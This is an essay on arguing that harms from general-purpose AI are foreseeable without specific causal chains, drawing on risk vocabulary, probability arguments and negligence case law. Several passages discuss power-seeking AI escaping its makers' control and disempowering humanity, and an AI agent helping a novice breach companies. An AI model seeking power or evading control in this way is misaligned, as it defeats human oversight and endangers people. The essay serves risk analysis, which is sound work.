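# Arguing that harms from general-purpose AI models are foreseeable without specific causal chains

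## The problem and the terms needed to state it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and people can build it into many different products, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Developers, evaluators and regulators have to judge what harm a general-purpose model might do, often before the public has used it. They claim that a certain kind of harm is foreseeable without specifying who will cause it, who will suffer it or what steps will lead to it.

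One such claim is that a model will let people with little hacking skill carry out damaging intrusions into company networks. This kind of claim can fail by being too vague or too specific. If it says only that "the model could cause harm", no outcome would contradict it, from a quiet year to a catastrophe. If it names the attacker, the victim, the method and the month, it will almost certainly be wrong, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.

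*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises AI companies' danger thresholds for loose wording. The thresholds often leave unclear whether the person using the model to attack a well-defended target is a novice or an expert, so two evaluators could run the same test and reach opposite verdicts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes, as a minimum, that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

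A forecast can do better than either extreme. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which held that AI "lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists" to get into systems and gather information. The assessment named no attacker or victim, but it set a two-year horizon, used a fixed scale of probability words, and estimated separately how much AI would help state agencies, organised criminals and novices at each stage of an attack. In a follow-up covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI-enabled intrusion tools would reach a wider range of attackers.

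People have already used general-purpose AI models to cause harm. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nobody could have named him or those companies beforehand. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the FBI was warning of intrusions with freely available AI tools, and that some of these intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. So for the models of late 2026, the general claim that people will use them to cause harm is closer to a description than a forecast. People still have to argue about how many more novices the next model will equip, how much damage they will do, and whether its safeguards will stop them.

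### Hazards, harms and the routes between them

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51 and written for people who draft international standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", and a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm. *Risk* is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people or property are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

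In the running example, the hazard is the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The hazardous event is a break-in by someone who could not have managed it without the model's help, and the harm is what the company and its customers lose as a result. The definition fits cyber attacks a little awkwardly, since money lost while a business stands idle counts as harm only on a broad reading of "damage to property".

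Distinguishing the hazard from the event is useful because they require different evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model has an ability, but evidence of actual break-ins has to come from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues combine the two in their glossary, which defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The ISO/IEC definition is more useful for a model that has an ability nobody has yet misused.

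A *harm class* is a set of harmful outcomes of the same kind, however they come about, such as mass-casualty attacks or large cyber losses. A *causal chain* is a step-by-step account of how one particular harm comes about, from model to victim. A *scenario* is a causal chain taken as an example of its class. The class of damaging intrusions by novices contains more scenarios than anyone will ever write, and the 14 breaches were scenarios from that class whether or not anyone had written them down. A claim's *level of abstraction* is how much it specifies about actor, method, target and time. "The model could cause harm" is at one end of that scale, and a claim that names the attacker and the date is at the other.

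Two professions use the term *threat model* differently. People in computer security have in mind the definition in the *threat modeling* entry of the glossary published by NIST, the US standards institute, which describes a form of risk assessment that models the attack and defence sides of a particular thing, such as a piece of data, an application or a system. The analyst starts from something worth protecting and asks how an attacker might get at it. In work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the analyst starts from the model and asks whom it might endanger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the aim as identifying "plausible ways that harm will stem from powerful capabilities", which includes describing the attackers, their motives and what the model adds to their means. A security engineer asked for a threat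 model of a chatbot may therefore list ways to steal the chatbot's data, when the policy team wanted to know how people could use the chatbot to harm others.

Even within frontier AI, the term "threat model" is broad. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats a threat model as a combination of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The developer commits to making a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that no threat model it has left out carries substantial risk. The second part of that case concerns routes to harm that nobody at the company has examined. The evaluation gave the developer 25% for the precision of its method, partly because the framework does not explain how to make that case.

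A threat model need not contain numbers, but a *risk model* is a set of scenarios or linked variables with assigned probabilities and sizes of harm. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend breaking each pathway into discrete, measurable steps, such as a language model helping a criminal group discover vulnerabilities. They also show how to state an acceptable level of risk, using the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This limit sets a kind of outcome, a probability and a period without specifying the attacker or the route.

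The remaining terms concern testing and arguing from tests, and a study by the think tank RAND illustrates most of them. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would make a harm class more likely. Evaluators may not attack real companies, so they use a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous activity. RAND's researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles on practice systems. They gave people eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and measured the *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that RAND's participants generally struggled and that the uplift was not statistically significant.

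A developer that relied on that result might have said that its model was below its *capability threshold*, the stated level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It might then have written a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in such an argument. An obvious defeater here was that the participants had chatbots that gave advice, while other people would soon have agents that did the work.

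### Why engineers could usually name the accident

Safety engineers have always had to make claims about accidents that had not happened yet, but they could usually describe the accident. An airliner has one purpose, and its designers know the speeds, heights and weights at which it will fly. A reactor stays in one place and makes heat. Campos and colleagues explain that analysts of such systems combine event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial fault forward, with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. The analysts can then estimate the probability and severity of the resulting scenarios, and a regulator can set a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion flight-hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. According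 to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable in the UK nuclear industry, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

All these figures are rates per unit of exposure, such as a flight-hour or a plant-year. Counting flight-hours makes sense because they are similar enough to one another, and the same is true of plant-years. It is hard to think of a comparable unit for a general-purpose model, since an hour of use may help with a homework essay or with a burglary.

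The classical lists were never complete. Campos and colleagues credit the trees with covering large parts of the risk landscape, and ISO/IEC describes "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. But engineers had a place to start. Under Guide 51, they identify the likely users, then the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard at each stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. They then estimate the risk and reduce it if it is too high. Each step depends on the one before. With a general-purpose model, the likely users are almost anybody and the uses are almost anything they can put into words, so the search for hazards has no clear boundary.

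Bengio and colleagues call such settings *open-ended domains*, in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way that people might use a system. They conclude that testing before release cannot anticipate all future failures. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that classical methods are strained because they were developed for "bounded, deterministic systems". Firms other than the developer also retrain models for their own purposes and build them into their own software, and no standard method exists for listing these dependencies.

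The capabilities of AI systems also change more between studies than an aircraft's operating limits change between inspections. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues repeated their challenges with an AI agent in place of a chatbot. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Some of those challenges had defeated technically trained people with AI assistance and a full working day, so the results went from reassuring to alarming in eight months.

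What a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect it to. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many consequential harms emerge only when firms build the model into applications and deploy it at scale, long after the developer's assessment. Benchmark scores may not reveal changes in a model's behavior. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

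For intrusions, the surroundings include the defenders. Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI may be strengthening defenders too, an effect that a test without defenders leaves out. The same model may do little harm to a company that patches its software promptly and a great deal to one that does not. Sabin reports that some incident response firms are now turning cases away because they lack resources. This shortage probably makes many intrusions more damaging, but no test of a model would reveal it.

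### Three questions inside "foreseeable"

People who agree on all of this can still quarrel over the word "foreseeable", because they use it to answer different questions.

One test of foreseeability is whether someone could have predicted the harm. Intrusions by novices pass this test, since NCSC predicted them in January 2024. But nearly any harm would pass, because people have written so much about what AI might do that a diligent searcher can find a forecast of it after the event.

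Whether a particular person or company should have predicted a harm depends on what they knew, what they could have found out with reasonable effort, and what position they held. A developer that runs its own hacking tests before release is in a different position from a small firm that uses the same model on a customer-service page. Courts are mostly concerned with this question, though their legal tests vary. An ISO/IEC guide addresses a similar question by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The guide mentions elderly people, children and people with disabilities as examples of users. It does not list thieves, although its definition does not exclude them.

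The guide also directs drafters to uses that are predictable from the collective experience of the product's users. Ladder owners have a lot of this experience. When a model has an ability that no earlier model had, its users have none, so anyone predicting its misuse has to draw on other experience, such as knowledge of what criminals already want and do.

Whether a harm was probable enough to act on depends on its likelihood, its severity and the burden of the precaution. A one per cent chance of helping somebody disable a hospital's network may justify months of delay, while a near certainty of helping somebody write a rude letter justifies no precaution. The answer also depends on the evidence available at the time. On the evidence of August 2025, a careful developer might have judged large uplift for novices too unlikely to justify major precautions, but by April 2026 the same developer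 would have had to revise that judgment.

Arguments about AI harm often go wrong by treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. A critic who finds an old forecast of a harm cannot conclude from that alone that the developer was at fault. Likewise, a developer that could not have known which company would suffer may still have had reason to act.

Anyone who makes or judges a claim about a harm class therefore has to work through several steps in order. The first is to establish whether, and on what grounds, a person can be confident of an outcome without knowing the route to it. If such grounds exist, the next steps are to word the claim so that evidence could refute it and to choose which classes of harm deserve a claim. The steps after that are to look for hazards, build a risk model with as much causal detail as the evidence supports, and test the AI model against it. The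 results go into an argument, often a safety case, and somebody later checks the prediction against what happened. Testing comes after the earlier steps because capability evaluations measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, and developers still have little guidance on how to get from one to the other.

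## Predicting an outcome without predicting the path

A pinball player can be sure that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table, because the table slopes and every route leads down, without knowing which route the ball will take. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts calculates that each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom is as large as the disks that the ball is hitting, and the route can no longer be predicted.

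Not knowing the path is therefore no reason in itself to doubt a claim about the outcome. But anyone who makes such a claim needs some other reason to expect that outcome. For harms from AI models, people have suggested that there are many paths to the harm, that most of the paths depend on one condition, that the harm is already common, or that somebody capable is trying to cause it.

### Why detailed stories are improbable

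The probability that two events both happen is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last term cannot exceed 1, so two events together are never more probable than either one alone, which is known as the conjunction rule. For example, "a novice uses the model to break into an organization" is at least as probable as "a novice uses the model to break into a hospital in March", although the second may sound more convincing because it is easier to picture. People who rate the detailed version as more probable commit what psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*.

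The rule also gives a way to estimate the probability of a complicated outcome: split it into required steps and multiply. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the possibility that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He used six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at tasks that confer power (65%).
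- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

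The product is about 5%. Carlsmith reported that it ranged from roughly 1% with optimistic inputs to roughly 40% with pessimistic ones, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also worried that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", unlike a forecast that the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is far greater, calls this style of estimate the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In a 2016 post, he cited the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each 50%. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people do not revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the early stages succeeding,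 and that they overlook other routes to the outcome. He adds that they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any event look improbable.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argued that somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between these figures, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the method.

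That suspicion is only partly justified. Soares's off-the-cuff answers to the six premises multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for a three-premise version. The extra premises lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was watching for this effect. But he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on the same six premises, so most of their disagreement must be about AI.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Where a hidden factor links the steps, he would make that factor a premise. For example, a forecaster could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely each stage was if he was. This seems the best advice that either side offers, because it still multiplies the probabilities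 but corrects them first.

In the same post, Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had looked for alternative routes and found none nearly as likely, and that he wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His request for more examples was fair, because the Trump forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked after it had gone wrong, and it cannot show that staged estimates are usually too low.

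The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A reviewer who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe, including nobody building superintelligence and superintelligence being unable to defeat humanity, and estimated a 2.6% chance that all five would fail. The reviewer said that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and added that people also make mistakes by forgetting to multiply probabilities.

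Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the figures conditional does not make them conditional. In a parody of the method, he gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year, and arrived at a 63% chance of extinction. He also pointed out that the five stages leave out deliberate misuse of an obedient AI. The reviewer had separately given that route a probability of 8%, three times that of the five-stage chain.

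In the running example, suppose an analyst lists five things a novice must achieve to cause a damaging intrusion, and gives each a 50% chance. Multiplied together, these give 3%. But an AI agent that can do the hardest of the five will probably manage the rest. If the analyst gives the last two steps 90%, assuming the first three have succeeded, the product rises to 10%. Neither figure is the probability that somebody will be harmed, because there are many novices and each can try again.

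### Adding up improbable paths

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) accepts that the usual story of an AI takeover has too many "burdensome details". He responds by describing several paths, any one of which would be bad enough. The paths vary in how the AI becomes dangerous, how it escapes its makers' control and how many such AIs there are.

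Such an argument is easy to put into numbers if the paths are independent, meaning that whether one of them happens does not affect the probability of the others. The harm is avoided only if every path fails, so one multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If a harm could occur through any of forty independent paths, each with a 2% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The harm is more likely than not, even though each path is unlikely. But this result depends heavily on the probability of each path and on how the paths are related.

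| Probability of each of 40 paths | How the paths are related | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No two can happen together | 80% |
| 2% | Independent | 55% |
| 2% | All need one condition, which has a 20% chance; independent of one another if it holds | 20% |
| 2% | All happen or none does | 2% |
| 0.1% | Independent | 4% |

For every row in the table, one could describe forty ways the damage might happen, so saying that novices can cause damage in dozens of ways does not by itself give a reason to prefer 55% to 2%.

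Treating related events as independent can be a serious mistake. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the case of the Clark family, who lost two babies. A paediatrician took the chance of one crib death, about 1 in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so the chance of two deaths was higher than that. When events tend to occur together, assuming independence leads to underestimates in a staged argument, where all of the events must happen, and to overestimates in a many-path argument, where at least one must happen.

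The estimates can also depend on one another even when the events do not. AI Impacts warns in *Against a General Factor of Doom* that people answering a series of questions about specific dangers may be expressing one general level of alarm each time. If a single analyst supplies all forty probabilities, an error in that analyst's outlook will probably affect all of them, so adding a second analyst who works separately is a better check than adding a forty-first path.

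Critics of many-path arguments also make the simpler objection that paths are easy to invent. Sotala builds his example scenarios by choosing options from a table, and a reader could combine the same options into many more in an afternoon. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) notes that one could split the harm from disinformation into the harm from disinformation distributed on Monday, on Tuesday, and so on. He concludes that a division into separate harms has to be natural and useful, though people can disagree about which divisions meet that standard.

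The arithmetic suggests a stricter test, which is whether the total stays nearly the same when someone splits a path in two. A 2% path should become two 1% paths, and the total grows only if the author gives each part the original 2%. Authors are tempted to do this because a small number feels safe at every step, which is also why staged estimates come out low. Soares makes the corresponding point about arguments in which any one of several things would be enough. Giving six of them about 50% each produces a probability near 63 in 64, whatever the subject.

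Counting opportunities for harm is safer than counting imagined scenarios, because the number of companies with poorly defended networks is a fact about the world, and so, in principle, is the number of people trying to break into them. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The independence assumption is again the weak point, because all hundred attempts may use the same model, and if that model isn't capable enough, they will all fail.

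Some people add a further path called "something we have not thought of". Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some concrete idea of what it contains. He recommends treating the combined probability of the scenarios people have examined as a lower bound on the risk, since unexamined scenarios can only add to it.

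Listing the ways humanity might survive AI gives an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) lists four: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Any way of surviving that the list omits makes this figure too high. If one person's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, and Dung proposes using such conflicts as a test.

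Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing what could prevent it (illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter). It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because we know from experience why people miss parties but have no experience of surviving superintelligence. The method suits intrusions better, because security teams have a long record of why attacks fail. An analyst could list the barriers (the model cannot do the task, its safeguards block the request, the company's defences stop the attack, the company recovers before it loses much) and be fairly confident that the list covers most cases.

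### When most paths share a condition

In the third row of the table, each path still has a 2% chance, because the shared condition has a 20% chance of holding and each path has a 10% chance if it does. The overall 20% chance that at least one of the forty paths occurs is a weighted average of two very different cases, about 98.5% if the condition holds and zero if it does not. Bates makes a related point about staged estimates of AI catastrophe in *Dissolving AI Risk*, arguing that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain across several orders of magnitude.

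An evaluator doesn't need to investigate forty scenarios when testing one condition would move the estimate from 20% to nearly 100% or nearly zero. For intrusions by novices, the obvious condition is that a model can carry out most of an intrusion without expert guidance. In April 2026, the AI agent solved all of Sperisen and colleagues' challenges, which made a whole group of scenarios more probable at once, including ones nobody had written down.

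Sotala uses the term *crucial capabilities* for abilities that could let an AI do enormous damage even if it were not better than people at everything. He argues that it would only need to be good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. He adds that "good enough" depends on the defences of the time. Testing the model alone therefore can't show whether it is good enough to do such damage.

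The condition also has to be one that all the paths need. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that a disaster may follow if C₁ and C₂ are both true, or if C₃ is true. Suppose that C₁ is the model's ability to find a way into a network, C₂ is a novice's willingness to use it, and C₃ is a criminal market where the novice can buy access that somebody else has obtained. A test showing that C₁ is false rules out the first route but not the second. A developer that concluded from this test that novices cannot cause damaging intrusions with the model would overlook the possibility that it helps novices who have bought access.

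A positive test is limited in a different way, because it removes only one obstacle and the other steps remain. The 98.5% figure above assumes that, once the condition holds, each of the forty paths has a 10% chance of leading to harm. If each had a 0.1% chance, the combined chance would be only about 4%.

An author can also assume a condition instead of estimating its probability. Bales does this openly in his account of how several harms from AI might combine into a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents will not pursue their goals without limit, and then asks whether a catastrophe is still plausible. This is a reasonable way to explore a danger, but the result is a conditional probability. Anyone who wants to act on it still has to estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold and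 multiply by that estimate, which brings back the uncertainty Bales set aside.

### Harms that already happen

Companies suffered intrusions long before general-purpose models existed. Bales illustrates the possible costs with the WannaCry attack on the UK's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. When a harm already occurs, an analyst can start with its current rate and ask how a model will change it.

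Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 damaging intrusions a year, and that for every successful intruder there is another person who would do the same but lacks the skill. A model that gives a tenth of those people the skill would add about 20 intrusions a year. An analyst can reach this figure without describing how any of the 20 would happen.

It is unclear how many people are held back from such attacks only by a lack of skill. Others may fear arrest, have no way to collect a ransom, or not be interested, and a better model does little to change that. Some experienced criminals will also use the model for intrusions they would have carried out anyway, so counting every AI-assisted intrusion as additional harm would exaggerate the effect. The attacker who breached 14 companies shows that an unskilled person can now do this, but one case does not establish how many others would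 do the same.

When the base rate is high, a useful claim has to be that the model will increase the number of intrusions or their size. With 200 intrusions a year, the probability of at least one is practically 100% with or without the model, so calculating it with the many-paths formula isn't useful. WannaCry is evidence of how large an intrusion can be, but we can't estimate a rate from a single event.

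The method is least reliable for the harms people worry about most, such as mass-casualty attacks. These are so rare that their historical rate is close to zero, and a small error in that rate or in the multiplier can change the estimate greatly. Even for common harms, past rates reflect how difficult and expensive they were to cause at the time. Criminals' response to a slightly cheaper tool may be a poor guide to what a larger number of them will do when an agent can do the skilled work for them.

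### Opponents who choose the path

The ball reaches the bottom of the pinball table without anybody steering it. A skilled opponent's win is predictable for a different reason, because the opponent steers the game toward it. Yudkowsky explains this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence*. He cannot guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and if he tried, he would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he is predicting that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Anyone who plays a modern chess engine can likewise predict their own defeat without predicting the engine's moves.

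In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader contrasts predicting a Kasparov win with predicting the path of a pinball. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because they leave out that he chooses each move based on where it will lead.

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a sceptical essay, suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from any sentence that uses it as an explanation to see whether anything is lost. A warning that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology, and so conquer the world, loses nothing when the word is deleted. Much writing about AI risk fails this test, and "attackers will get in by using the model's advanced capabilities" would fail it too. But the test does not refute the chess argument, because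 the claim that Kasparov "will find a way to win" rests on his record in other games and would be empty without it.

To apply the argument to an AI model, one has to know that somebody has a goal, that others oppose it, and that one side is much more skilled. For intrusions, the goal is the easiest of these to establish, because many criminals want money and some can safely be expected to look for companies they can rob. Far fewer people want to cause mass deaths, so predicting that harm requires evidence that somebody has the goal. In both cases, much of the skill comes from the model, and its safeguards may prevent the person with the goal from using that skill.

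The contest resembles chess only loosely. A company that loses the first exchange may suffer little damage because it can restore its systems from a backup, which a chess player cannot do. But attackers, unlike chess players, can choose the weakest opponent they can find and play as often as they like, so a modest advantage in skill may be enough for them to win somewhere.

The gap in skill is the hardest to establish, because it depends on the skill of both sides. Carlsmith notes that even an AI system skilled at hacking in some absolute sense has to succeed against the defences of its own time. Sperisen and colleagues' challenges had no defenders, so their results show that the agent is skilled, but not how far ahead of anyone it is.

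A single measure of skill can also mislead. In *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, apriiori (2025) quotes a story in which a character describes a difference in chess ratings as a summary of many small differences in skill, which mostly favor the same player across the positions the two are likely to reach. A score on practice systems is a similar summary, and it predicts success against company networks only to the extent that those networks resemble the practice systems.

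With all three established, an analyst can expect the stronger side to win most of the games it plays. To estimate how many games it will play, the analyst has to go back to counting the people who want to attack and the companies they can reach.

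## How courts decide whether a harm was foreseeable

In negligence cases, courts generally require that a careful person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, but not exactly how it would happen or how bad it would be. A court can therefore hold a defendant responsible for an accident even if nobody could have predicted the exact chain of events that caused it. Judges have found this rule hard to apply because they have to decide what counts as a kind of harm.

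To win a negligence case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, acted carelessly, and thereby caused harm closely enough connected to the carelessness. English lawyers treat that connection as a question of remoteness, and American lawyers treat it as a question of proximate cause. Foreseeability can matter to each of these requirements, and Zipursky, in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, remarks on its "accordion-like meaning".

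The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, lists the main factors in deciding whether someone was careless: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of preventing it. This follows Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which omitting a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the loss. If a $1,000 fence would remove a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, P × L is $2,000, which is more than the fence costs, so leaving it out is careless. A defendant who never thought about the risk can still be careless if a reasonable person would have. Sometimes a reasonable person would also have investigated the risk.

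### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In *Re Polemis* (1921), a plank fell into a ship's hold and struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapor and destroyed the ship. The English court held the defendants liable even though the risk was unforeseeable. The Privy Council took the opposite view in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), on appeal from New South Wales. As Owen recounts in *Figuring Foreseeability*, a ship had discharged oil, which spread across the water to a wharf. Workers there dropped molten metal that set fire to cotton floating on the oil, and the fire destroyed the wharf. The Privy Council held that the company that had chartered the ship was not liable because the fire was unforeseeable.

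*A Reconciliation Problem in Remoteness*, a case note in the *Sydney Law Review*, reports that the judges thought it neither logical nor just to make people pay for unforeseeable consequences merely because they were also liable for other damage, however trivial. But the judges accepted that nobody knows "all the processes of nature", so a plaintiff did not have to show that the exact consequences were foreseeable, only that the damage was "of such a kind" as a reasonable person should have foreseen. They left open whether "kind" referred to the injury, to the events that led to it, or to both.

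The best-known application of the rule is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). One evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp and explored the hole. After they climbed out, the eight-year-old tripped over the lamp and knocked it in. Some of the paraffin escaped and vaporized, and the flame ignited the vapor, causing an explosion. The boy fell into the manhole and was severely burned.

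Experts considered this sequence very unlikely, and the Scottish courts ruled against the boy because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. All five judges in the House of Lords reversed that ruling. They held that the workmen should have expected children to play with the lamps and burn themselves, and Lord Guest called the explosion "simply one way in which burning might be caused". Lord Jenkins thought it would be wrong to award damages to a boy who spilled a lamp over his clothes but not to one whose lamp exploded in his face. Lord Reid added that it made no difference that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

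Reid also set a limit, using an earlier case in which a man carrying a tea urn let it slip and scalded some children. If a ceiling had collapsed and upset the urn, he said, the people who had failed to move the children would not have been liable, because the ceiling would have caused the injury. The lamp in Edinburgh, by contrast, was "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably.

The plaintiff in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) lost. A fellow worker accidentally knocked a loose asbestos-cement cover into a cauldron of very hot molten liquid. The heat caused a chemical change in the cement that produced water, which turned to steam and made the liquid erupt a minute or two later, burning Doughty. Nobody knew that the covers could do this until the accident was investigated. The employers should have realized that a falling cover might splash someone, but the eruption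 burned Doughty after the danger of a splash had passed.

The Court of Appeal ruled against Doughty. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, said that the lamp in that case had been a known danger, but the cover had not. Doughty's side argued that the eruption was just a larger splash, but Lord Justice Harman held that it was an entirely different kind of event.

An American court had reached a more generous result in *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949). *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells the case for AI researchers. A company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of one of the machines with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the burning rat, but the court held the company liable because a reasonable person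 would have feared a gasoline explosion in that room.

### One accident, two descriptions

*Hughes* and *Doughty* are hard to tell apart. In both cases, somebody knocked an object somewhere it should not have been, an unusual reaction followed, and a person suffered burns from a substance everybody knew could burn. The outcomes depended largely on how the judges described the accidents.

| Case | A broad description | A narrower description | Result |
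|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wagon Mound* | Spilled oil damages a wharf | Oil floating on water catches fire | Not liable |
| *Hughes* | A lamp burns a child | Paraffin vapor explodes in a manhole | Liable |
| *Doughty* | Hot liquid burns a worker after a cover falls in | A chemical change in the cover makes the liquid erupt | Not liable |
| *Daniels* | Gasoline ignites near a heater | A burning rat runs into a machine | Liable |

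A reasonable person could have foreseen each harm as broadly described, and the plaintiffs won when the judges used the broad description. The courts treated the more narrowly described harms as unforeseeable. Owen quotes the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who complained that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing".

The case note reconciles *Hughes* and *Doughty* by drawing on the third judge in *Doughty*, Lord Justice Diplock. He found that the employers had not been careless, because their only duty was to avoid splashing people, and knocking the cover in did not in itself breach that duty. The Post Office workmen in *Hughes*, by contrast, had been careless about a risk of burns, and the boy suffered burns. The distinction is convincing, but the other two judges in *Doughty* seem to have assumed that the employers were careless and still ruled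 against Doughty. Their decision therefore rests on treating a splash and an eruption as different kinds of event.

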